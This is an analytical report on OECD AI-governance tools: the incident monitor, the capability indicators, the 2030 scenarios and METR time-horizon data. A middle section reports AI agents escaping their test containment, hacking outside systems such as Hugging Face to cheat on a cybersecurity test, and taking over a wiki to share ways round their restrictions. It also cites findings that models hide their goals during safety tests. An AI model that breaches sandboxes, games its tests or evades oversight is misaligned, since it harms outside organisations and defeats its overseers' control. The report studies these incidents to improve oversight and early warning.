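The OECD wrote the framework for science ministries, regulators, foresight units and agencies in fields such as health and the environment, but did not divide the 22 key actions among them. The table sorts one main recommendation from each element.

| Recommendation | Addressee | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build values into research, design and regulation | "Innovation actors" | None | None |
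| Scan for, diagnose and appraise new technologies | Not named, presumably governments | None | None |
| Match public engagement to the technology | Not named, presumably governments | None | None |
| Assess and adapt rules in repeated cycles | Not named, presumably regulators | None, and no set length for a cycle | None |
| Develop international principles and standards | Not named, presumably governments acting together | None | None |

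The other 17 actions also have no deadline and no way to check whether a government has carried them out, and none makes a particular ministry or agency responsible. This is partly because the OECD was writing for dozens of governments at once. OPSI could assign suggestions to Finland's Ministry of Finance because it was advising one country whose institutions it had studied.

The only timetable connected with the framework is in the OECD Declaration, where ministers welcomed a review of progress five to ten years after the Declaration's adoption, between 2029 and 2034. That review would cover the Declaration, and the ministers did not specify what it should measure. They also asked the OECD for further guidance on technology governance but did not set a date for it.

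This is partly because the OECD classes the framework as a policy paper, whereas formal Recommendations come with regular reports on whether countries are carrying them out. OECD committees or the Council received such reports on 11 Recommendations in the year or so to June 2025 (OECD, 2025).

The five elements can gain more detail and some follow-up when the OECD attaches them to a Recommendation, as it has done for neurotechnology. *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes a toolkit that uses the elements to help countries implement the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on neurotechnology, with possible actions and examples under 13 goals. Biotechnology may be next, because the synthetic biology paper is part of the preparation for a Recommendation that the OECD expected to complete by the end of 2026.

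## Early warning through incident monitoring and capability indicators

The 2024 framework calls for governments to scan for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of changes that may become important. The OECD has built two tools that could supply such signals for AI. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects press reports of actual or possible harm from AI systems. The AI Capability Indicators compare what AI systems can do with human abilities. Both existed by 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests. Neither tool gave much warning, because AIM recorded the break-ins only after they had become news, in one case about four months after the event, and the indicators do not cover the behaviour involved.

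### How the monitor turns news into entries

The OECD launched AIM in November 2023 and changed its method a year later. The current method, described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into an "event". AIM takes only the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition, which is about 1,000 a day.

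Two OpenAI language models then sort the events. The smaller, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger, GPT-4o, checks the rest and labels each one an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The two models repeat the process on the text of the individual articles, and if the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one. For example, an event that was first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

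Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and who suffered it. It uses three articles, each from a different outlet, with preference for outlets that rank highly in their own countries. The system then finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event gets its own entry.

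The OECD does not independently verify the news reports. It also uses OpenAI's models to help decide whether OpenAI's own failures count as incidents. This looks like a conflict of interest, but the 2026 entries show no obvious favouritism, since several describe those failures bluntly.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a hospital's AI system misses a stroke and the patient is harmed as a result, that is an incident, but if engineers discover the fault before any patient is hurt, it is a hazard. The paper also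 proposes more severe categories, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster".

Hazards should be the more useful category for early warning because they come before the harm, but the monitor's hazard category includes many things that are not near misses.

### What the counts measure

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,100 two months earlier, an increase of roughly 25 a day. The methodology gives two different daily averages, about 10 and about 30. Some of the growth may come from older cases, which the OECD has been relabelling with a new method.

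A rising number of reported incidents is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the press also writes more about AI. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while the system's developers at the OECD described the share as stable in a presentation. Neither finding shows that AI is becoming safer, because the share can fall simply when journalists write more about other AI topics, such as stock prices and new products.

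Another problem is that the hazard label covers warnings as well as near misses. Of the 17 most recent entries whose labels were fully explained on the front page in early December, nine were hazards. Seven of those nine were mainly about somebody's warning, including Elon Musk's about human extinction, the Greek prime minister's about deepfakes and the Danish central bank's about cyberattacks. These warnings may well be right, but they are not events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. An analyst who wants to know whether near misses are becoming more common would have to remove them first.

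The monitor's reliance on the media may also make its data unrepresentative, as Perset and colleagues acknowledge. Reporters are more likely to hear about a fake photograph of a celebrity, who can call a press conference, than about a job application wrongly rejected by an AI system, because the applicant may never find out about the error.

The same bias limits what researchers can learn from trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and health, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking one, and others come and go. These trends indicate what the public is likely to be hearing about. But a theme's share can shrink because the problem has become less common or because editors have lost interest in it, and researchers can't tell which from the data.

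The OECD's remedy is to collect reports from people with direct knowledge of a case. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that records from different countries and sectors would be comparable. AIM already uses some of these criteria, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. The OECD planned to use the framework for outside submissions too, and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

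Submissions could bring in near misses that no journalist has heard of, which would be a large improvement. But the framework does not require anyone to submit, and even with a better reporting form, a company that has just discovered an embarrassing failure still has good reasons to keep quiet.

### The AI Capability Indicators

An incident database records only events that have already happened or that somebody fears. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in beta in June 2025, instead describe what AI systems can do. They cover nine human abilities, each on a five-level scale. The tasks hardest for AI are at the top of each scale, and level 5 means roughly human performance. The published scores describe the AI systems of late 2024.

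| Ability | Level in late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking | 2 |
| Manipulation (handling physical objects) | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

The scales let an official compare AI with the demands of a job or a school curriculum without understanding dozens of technical tests. A labour ministry could check whether a job depends mostly on language or on handling objects, and expect more change if it depends on language. The common scales also make it easier to discuss possible futures, and Hobbs and colleagues used them to describe their scenarios for 2030.

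However, the levels only rank difficulty. A system at level 4 is not twice as capable as one at level 2, and moving up a level may take a year on one scale and ten years on another. An average of the nine scores would therefore mean very little.

The age of the scores is a bigger problem for early warning. By July 2026 they described systems more than a year and a half old. That month, according to The Next Web, an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw and then hacked another company. A ministry still relying on the score of 2 for problem solving would have badly underestimated what AI could do. Annual scores would help, though even a year is a long gap in this field.

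The indicators would not have predicted the break-ins even with up-to-date scores. None of the nine scales measures hacking, which draws on several abilities. The scales also do not measure what a system tends to do when a task is too hard or a rule blocks it. A high problem-solving score could mean that a model is good at finding software flaws, but not that it will use them to break into somebody else's computers.

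### Reading weak signals

Perset and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring and present AIM as an example of both. Sentinel monitoring searches news, social media and research for weak signals, while real-time monitoring tracks events as they unfold. AIM fits the second description better because it covers only events that have reached the news.

Sentinel monitoring is part of horizon scanning. The OECD working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (April 2026) examines 129 exercises carried out between 2020 and 2025 by organisations ranging from government units to international initiatives. Some use AI to analyse the material. The paper emphasises that early signals are hard to interpret, and calls for robust standards and international collaboration so that scanning informs decisions.

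An analyst can misread a weak signal by dismissing something important or by taking noise seriously. If a model tries to get around a restriction in a laboratory test, for example, this may be an oddity of that test or the first sign of a pattern of behaviour that will matter once the model has internet access. If governments react to every oddity, they waste money and people stop listening to the warnings, but if they wait until the meaning is clear, they lose the extra time to act that an early warning should give them.

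Perset and colleagues also identify projecting weak signals into possible futures as a challenge, and recommend combining monitoring with technology assessment and foresight. This is sensible because a scenario describes what a seemingly trivial signal might lead to, which gives an analyst a reason to notice it, although someone still has to decide when a signal deserves action.

### The break-ins of 2026

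The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their isolated environment during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AIM entry dated 21 July. Another entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI did not detect it for days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in mid-July. OpenAI took responsibility nearly a week later, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*.

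Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations between April and July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that the incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. They mostly blamed small operational mistakes, which gave models internet access, and tasks so difficult that the agents cheated.

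The outside testing firm Irregular was involved in some of the cases. According to The Next Web, the made-up target in one of its tests had the same name as a real website, and the model had internet access by mistake. The model broke into the real site, found login details and used them. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) links Irregular's misconfigured environment with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

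The longest delay involved DseWiki, a German programming site. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over the site and posted more than 18,000 messages, partly to share ways around their restrictions, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). A report made the takeover public on 4 September, and the AIM entry is dated 6 September.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Date of an early AIM entry |
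|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | May | 4 September | 6 September |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April to July | 30 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Mid-July (the breach), by 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 21 July |

AIM kept up with the news quite well. It processes events one to four days after they appear in the press, so an entry may go online slightly later than its date suggests. Most of the delay came before the first public report. In the wiki case, about four months passed between the event and that report, and two days between the report and the date of the entry. A faster monitor would have shortened the delay by a day or two at most.

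Companies were sometimes unaware of problems rather than hiding them. OpenAI staff failed to notice for weeks that models in a cybersecurity test had started doing something other than answering the questions, according to a Washington Post article quoted in the AI Incident Database. The earliest evidence was in the company's logs, which neither AIM nor a government could access.

The entries also do not each represent a separate event, because AIM is likely to treat an article published more than four days after an event as describing a new one. The Hugging Face breach therefore appears in several entries, as new articles described OpenAI's response, calls for testimony and official investigations. At least three overlapping entries are dated 10 August alone. One of them, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), adds the Chinese company Moonshot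 to the list of developers.

The summary of another entry from that day, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), describes agents hacking outside companies, but AIM labelled the entry a hazard on the grounds that there was "no realized harm". The accompanying explanation describes an article about the need for regulation and possible future catastrophes, so the label probably reflects the article's emphasis. A researcher who filtered the database for incidents would miss this entry, even though it concerns real break-ins.

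The break-ins were still under discussion months later. On 4 December, the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which gives its authors' own views, linked to an AIM entry dated 8 October for incidents involving Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. By then, policymakers had to decide how to respond to a known problem.

### Whether earlier signals pointed to the break-ins

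In September 2025, AIM recorded the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025). OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that advanced models could hide their goals and adapt to avoid detection during safety tests. With hindsight, this entry was the closest thing to a warning in AIM, because it concerned tests and came ten months before the attack on Hugging Face.

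The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an entry from May, described how criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Together, the two entries suggested that models might evade controls and that AI could help find ways into protected systems.

Neither entry suggested that agents might escape through the tests themselves. The May entry was about people using AI as a tool, whereas nobody told the agents in July to attack Hugging Face. A third candidate, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), is closer in subject but is dated 17 July, after the attack had ended.

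These entries would also have been hard to pick out in advance. At 10 to 30 entries a day, AIM added roughly 3,000 to 9,000 between the September 2025 entry and the attack, and many would have looked just as ominous. Early warning would have required an analyst to connect the September finding with the design of security tests and then ask companies how well they isolated their models, which is work that AIM could have supported but doesn't do itself.

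The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 31 July post by the law professor Lee Tiedrich, gives another warning. It relays a finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world, partly because test environments differ from real ones. The break-ins involved a different fault, a missing or failed barrier between test environments and the real world, so better predictions of real-world performance would not by themselves have kept the models contained.

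### Indicators that precede harm

The OECD's tools produce three kinds of information that governments could confuse: incident entries, capability scores and hazard entries. An incident entry records harm that has already occurred, but it can help prevent later cases, as an air crash report does. A capability score can provide early warning if it is recent and measures something relevant. A hazard entry can also do so if it describes an event and not just an opinion.

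Near misses are probably the most useful early indicators, because they show which safeguard is weak before anyone gets hurt. In this case they would have included a model probing the edge of its test environment, or reaching the internet without doing any damage. Companies see such events first, and often nobody else sees them.

The European Union has gone further than the OECD in asking for information about near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the EU's AI Act does not mention near misses, but its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models mentions them three times. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI did in 2025, agree to draw on near misses when they identify risks. They must also fully reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable.

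This is an improvement, but it mostly governs what companies track and do internally. The commitment to report to regulators covers serious incidents, so a regulator could still learn of a pattern of near misses only after one has turned into something worse.

### Who had to respond

Nobody has a duty to act on an AIM entry. Every entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, and the OECD has not made any count or capability score a trigger for an agreed action. The legal duties that applied to the break-ins came chiefly from the AI Act.

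Under the act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after the break-ins in the table.

It is unclear which break-ins the reporting duty covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. OpenAI disclosed that case to the AI Office. It also filed a report on the wiki takeover, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) confirmed. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report the takeover, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and taking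 over a dormant wiki is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

The OECD's broader definition of an incident includes harm to property or communities even when it isn't serious, so an event can count as an incident in AIM but fall below the threshold of European law. This suits a database, which should collect minor cases because they may reveal a pattern. It also means a government can't treat the number of AIM incidents as the number of cases that companies should have reported.

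OpenAI's reporting was uneven. It had not formally reported another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation that raises the question of whether the AI Act even covers models that escape from tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and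 how the companies monitor the use of their models.

By then, OpenAI had stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had temporarily halted training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. In the United States, members of Congress demanded testimony and Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

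These responses were substantial, but they all came after the break-ins. Officials would have learned of each case from AIM at about the same time as from a newspaper. To learn of problems sooner, governments would need access to companies' testing records. They would also need someone with the authority to ask for changes while a problem is still a near miss.

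## Four scenarios for AI progress to 2030

To help governments think about future AI systems, Hobbs and colleagues published four scenarios on 3 February 2026, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030. They called all four plausible and gave no probabilities. Each scenario included numerical projections, and by November 2026 AI models had exceeded all four projections for software tasks. The evidence on most other abilities is much less clear.

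### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and used foresight methods such as horizon scanning and driver mapping (listing the forces that push a trend up or down). The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the result.

Eight of the nine experts worked at universities: Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Nick Jennings (Loughborough), Gopal Ramchurn (Southampton), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Hiroshi Ishiguro (Osaka) and Álvaro Soto (Pontifical Catholic University of Chile). The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team chose them for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. None is listed as working for a company that trains leading AI models, although such companies hold much of the best evidence about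 future progress. Russell had also co-chaired the expert group that reviewed the scenarios, so the review was not fully independent of the interviews.

The abilities the experts expected AI to have by 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even within several decades.

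The evidence for the scenarios ends in October 2025, but their starting scores come from the AI Capability Indicators for late 2024. The scenario in which AI stays roughly where it was in late 2025 therefore has the same scores as late 2024, which leave out the progress made in the year between.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
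| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical. They come from the team's judgement of what each scenario would involve, not from a calculation.

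### From a plateau to human-level AI

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the AI of 2030 closely resembles the AI of 2025, though it is easier to use and built into more products. People still have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. The historical comparison is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because going faster was impractical.

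In late 2025, the case for a stall rested partly on signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, did no better in user rankings than an updated version of the much cheaper GPT-4o. Developers had also begun rewarding models for reasoning step by step to a correct answer, but this worked best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. The computing power used for this training was growing about tenfold a year and, by one estimate, would reach the limit of the available supply in 2026.

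Between 2012 and 2023, however, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. A complete stall would require that improvement to stop mattering as well, and Hobbs and colleagues themselves thought further advances likely.

In the Progress Slows scenario, AI systems can handle well-defined jobs that would take a person hours or days. People define the task, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. The precedent for this slowdown is antibiotic research. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, then found fewer once they had made the easy discoveries.

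The rising cost of training is one reason to expect a slowdown. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, and investors may not keep paying if the gains shrink. They were still paying in 2025, when analysts projected that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over two years. Some of that money was for serving customers rather than training better models, so it is only moderate evidence of what the companies expected from further training.

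In the Progress Continues scenario, AI advances as remarkably in the five years to 2030 as it did in the previous five. AI systems carry out many month-long professional projects that are entirely digital. People set the general direction and limits, and the systems often work independently within them. The systems still can't learn continuously as people do, but come close by combining very long working memories, databases of key facts and frequent retraining. This progress is compared to Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power about every two years over five decades.

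This scenario depends on continued growth in the supply of computing power. According to an estimate cited in the paper, by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Such a training run might draw about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States used at the time. The main argument against the scenario is that weaknesses in learning, creativity and self-monitoring might persist despite new methods, however much computing power developers buy.

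In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. They pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change, working with people where necessary. Robots also improve quickly but mostly remain less capable than human workers. The precedent is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.

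The main argument for acceleration is that AI can speed up AI research. In 2025 the evidence was mixed. One set of randomised trials found that developers completed tasks at a 26% higher rate with coding assistants, and another trial found a 30% improvement in completion time. But a third study found that experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Shortages of electricity or computing power for experiments could limit the benefit of faster coding.

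Newer evidence favours acceleration more strongly. The most important is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the non-profit AI evaluator had extensive access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution. The comparison period ends in the same month as the OECD's evidence, so the finding concerns the period the scenarios cover. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

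A doubling of speed also does not guarantee further doublings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since more research labour has already produced faster progress. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still begin to limit progress later.

Each scenario has two variants, in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the rest. If progress stalls, there could still be better specialised tools, or simple agents that carry out small tasks on a computer. If it slows, robots could still be surprisingly good, or AI could still have poor social skills. If it continues, AI might still have a poor memory, or be capable only of digital work. The variants of Progress Accelerates are AGI, which here means human level on all nine scales, and superintelligence, which exceeds human level on the seven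 cognitive scales and reaches it on the two physical ones.

In the four scenarios, human direction decreases as AI improves, but the experts pointed out that it is also a design choice. A hospital could require a doctor to approve every decision by an AI system that no longer needed the help, and a company could let a much weaker system act unsupervised. A government therefore can't predict how much control people will have in 2030 from the capability scores alone.

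### Rebuilding the software projection

Hobbs and colleagues quantified the scenarios using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, here 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, used as a measure of difficulty, not the time the AI runs. METR times human experts on many tasks, tests the AI on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the AI's predicted success rate falls to 50%.

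The starting point is OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of 137 minutes. One passage in the paper gives 217 minutes, probably by mistake, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The long-run trend was for time horizons to double every seven months.

If that pace continues, the horizon after t months is 137 × 2^(t/7) minutes. The 56 months from October 2025 to June 2030 allow eight doublings, which multiply the horizon by 256, to 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours. The paper gives this as 24 days.

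The figure is correct only if a day means 24 hours. With eight-hour working days, 585 hours would be 73 days. Two other figures in the paper also fit 24-hour days. In the stalled scenario, the paper converts 1,482 minutes of scientific reasoning to "1 day", although it would fill three working days. The paper also stops its projections at 43,830 minutes and calls this roughly a month, which is correct if every hour of the month counts. At 40 hours a week, it is more than four months of work.

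The unit matters because the horizon measures human working time, and people don't work around the clock. A person working 40 hours a week would need nearly 15 weeks to do 585 hours of work. The "24 days" in Progress Continues therefore means more than three months of work, whereas the tasks in the scenario's description take a person roughly a month. An official who reads the figure as 24 working days will underestimate the projection by two-thirds.

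The other three paths change the doubling time:

- **Progress Stalls** allows one more doubling, to 274 minutes, or a little over four and a half hours. The paper gives 4 hours.
- **Progress Slows** makes each doubling take 30% longer than the one before: 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8 and so on. This leaves room for about 4.6 doublings by mid-2030, which gives 57 hours. The paper gives 2 days, again counting 24 hours to a day, but it is about seven working days.
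- **Progress Accelerates** makes each doubling 10% faster than the one before: 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7. The horizon passes the one-month limit in early 2029, so the paper gives it as more than a month.

The two fastest paths are further apart by 2030 than they appear with the limit applied. Without it, the accelerating path doubles more than 15 times and reaches roughly 90,000 hours, about 150 times the continuing path. That would be 45 years of full-time work, and it is hard to say what a single task of that length would be. The formula breaks down in August 2031, when the projected horizon becomes infinite. This happens because each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into 70 months.

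Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, but they call this figure "relatively arbitrary". Nobody can measure the rate well, and changing it moves the date of the Progress Accelerates scenario by years. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, could arrive in 2034 if each were only 3% faster, and could still arrive by 2037 with no acceleration.

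### Where each path stood in November 2026

The projections run to mid-2030, but officials can check them before then. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's latest measurements. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% (METR, 2026). A fair comparison has to allow for this change. On the new set, the OECD's starting point of 137 minutes would have been about 212. The table shows each path's horizon 13 months after October 2025, with and without the 55% increase.

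| Path | November 2026, original tasks | November 2026, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Progress Slows | 7.2 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Progress Continues | 8.3 hours | 12.8 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 8.8 hours | 13.7 hours |
| METR's measurement | | Up to 27 hours |

Even after the adjustment, the measured horizon was about twice that of the fastest path and nearly four times that of the stalled one. Counting from August 2025, when METR first measured GPT-5, would raise the Progress Continues horizon to about 16 hours, still far too low.

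The gap opened less than three weeks after the scenarios came out, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, roughly what the adjusted Progress Continues path would reach in the autumn. The estimate was very imprecise, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

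Kinniment and colleagues dealt with this by adding harder tasks, which creates a new problem for the comparison because the 55% adjustment covers the change in January but not the one in November. To bring the 27 hours down to the Progress Continues path, the newest tasks would have to inflate the horizon by a factor of about two. That is conceivable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's older data, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

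The doubling time is better evidence because it would not change if every horizon were too long by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main worry was that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could make the trend itself wrong. The available data could not test for this bias.

The OECD's paths also underestimated the pace of progress. In the accelerating path, the doubling time was a little under six months by November 2026 and would not fall to 3.6 months until about August 2028. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI models will reach the mid-2030 level of the Progress Continues scenario in the first half of 2028. They may not, since this projection relies on the same kind of extrapolation that made the OECD's paths too slow.

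The OECD based Progress Continues on the trend since 2019, but progress had already become faster. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days (about 3.6 months) on its original tasks and 89 days on the January set. Measured against that recent trend, November's result looks like continued fast progress, so it does not clearly show that Progress Accelerates has come true for software. If the OECD had used the faster rate for Progress Continues, the scenario would have fitted the data much better.

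Other analysts also concluded that the acceleration had begun before the scenarios. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by the reasoning models that developers began releasing in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a large share of spending on computing power. By November 2026, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year.

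Models can improve by different amounts, however, even when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The OECD's long-run trend is a doubtful guide because it includes this easier range. The recent gains began well above 30 minutes, so the easier range doesn't account for them.

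### What this leaves open

Progress Stalls is no longer a plausible scenario for software. AI did not level off near its late-2025 abilities, and no reasonable correction to METR's figures would suggest that it had. Progress Slows also describes the first year poorly, because it implies that doublings would take longer, and they did not. A slowdown could still come. Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid advances until 2027 could be followed by a plateau, but that plateau would be far higher than the one in Progress Stalls. A government that used Progress Stalls to plan for software jobs should plan for this later plateau instead.

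Success on METR's tasks doesn't translate directly into success at work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR found in earlier work that AI did worse on messier tasks. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The 27-hour horizon is also for a 50% success rate. At 80%, it would be five to ten times shorter, or roughly three to five hours, if the usual relationship holds. A bank would probably want much better odds than 80% before letting AI change its payment software.

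Models did worse on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

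Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison depends on converting scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index into time horizons, which he acknowledges critics have questioned. Even if these ratios are several times too high, the gap is large, which is a good reason not to treat METR's 27 hours as a measure of how much professional work AI can take over.

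These findings fit the experts' expectation that open-ended tasks would lag behind structured ones. They also make it hard to say which scenario describes office work as a whole. A coding benchmark suggests very rapid progress, while the internal company data look more like the early part of the Progress Slows scenario.

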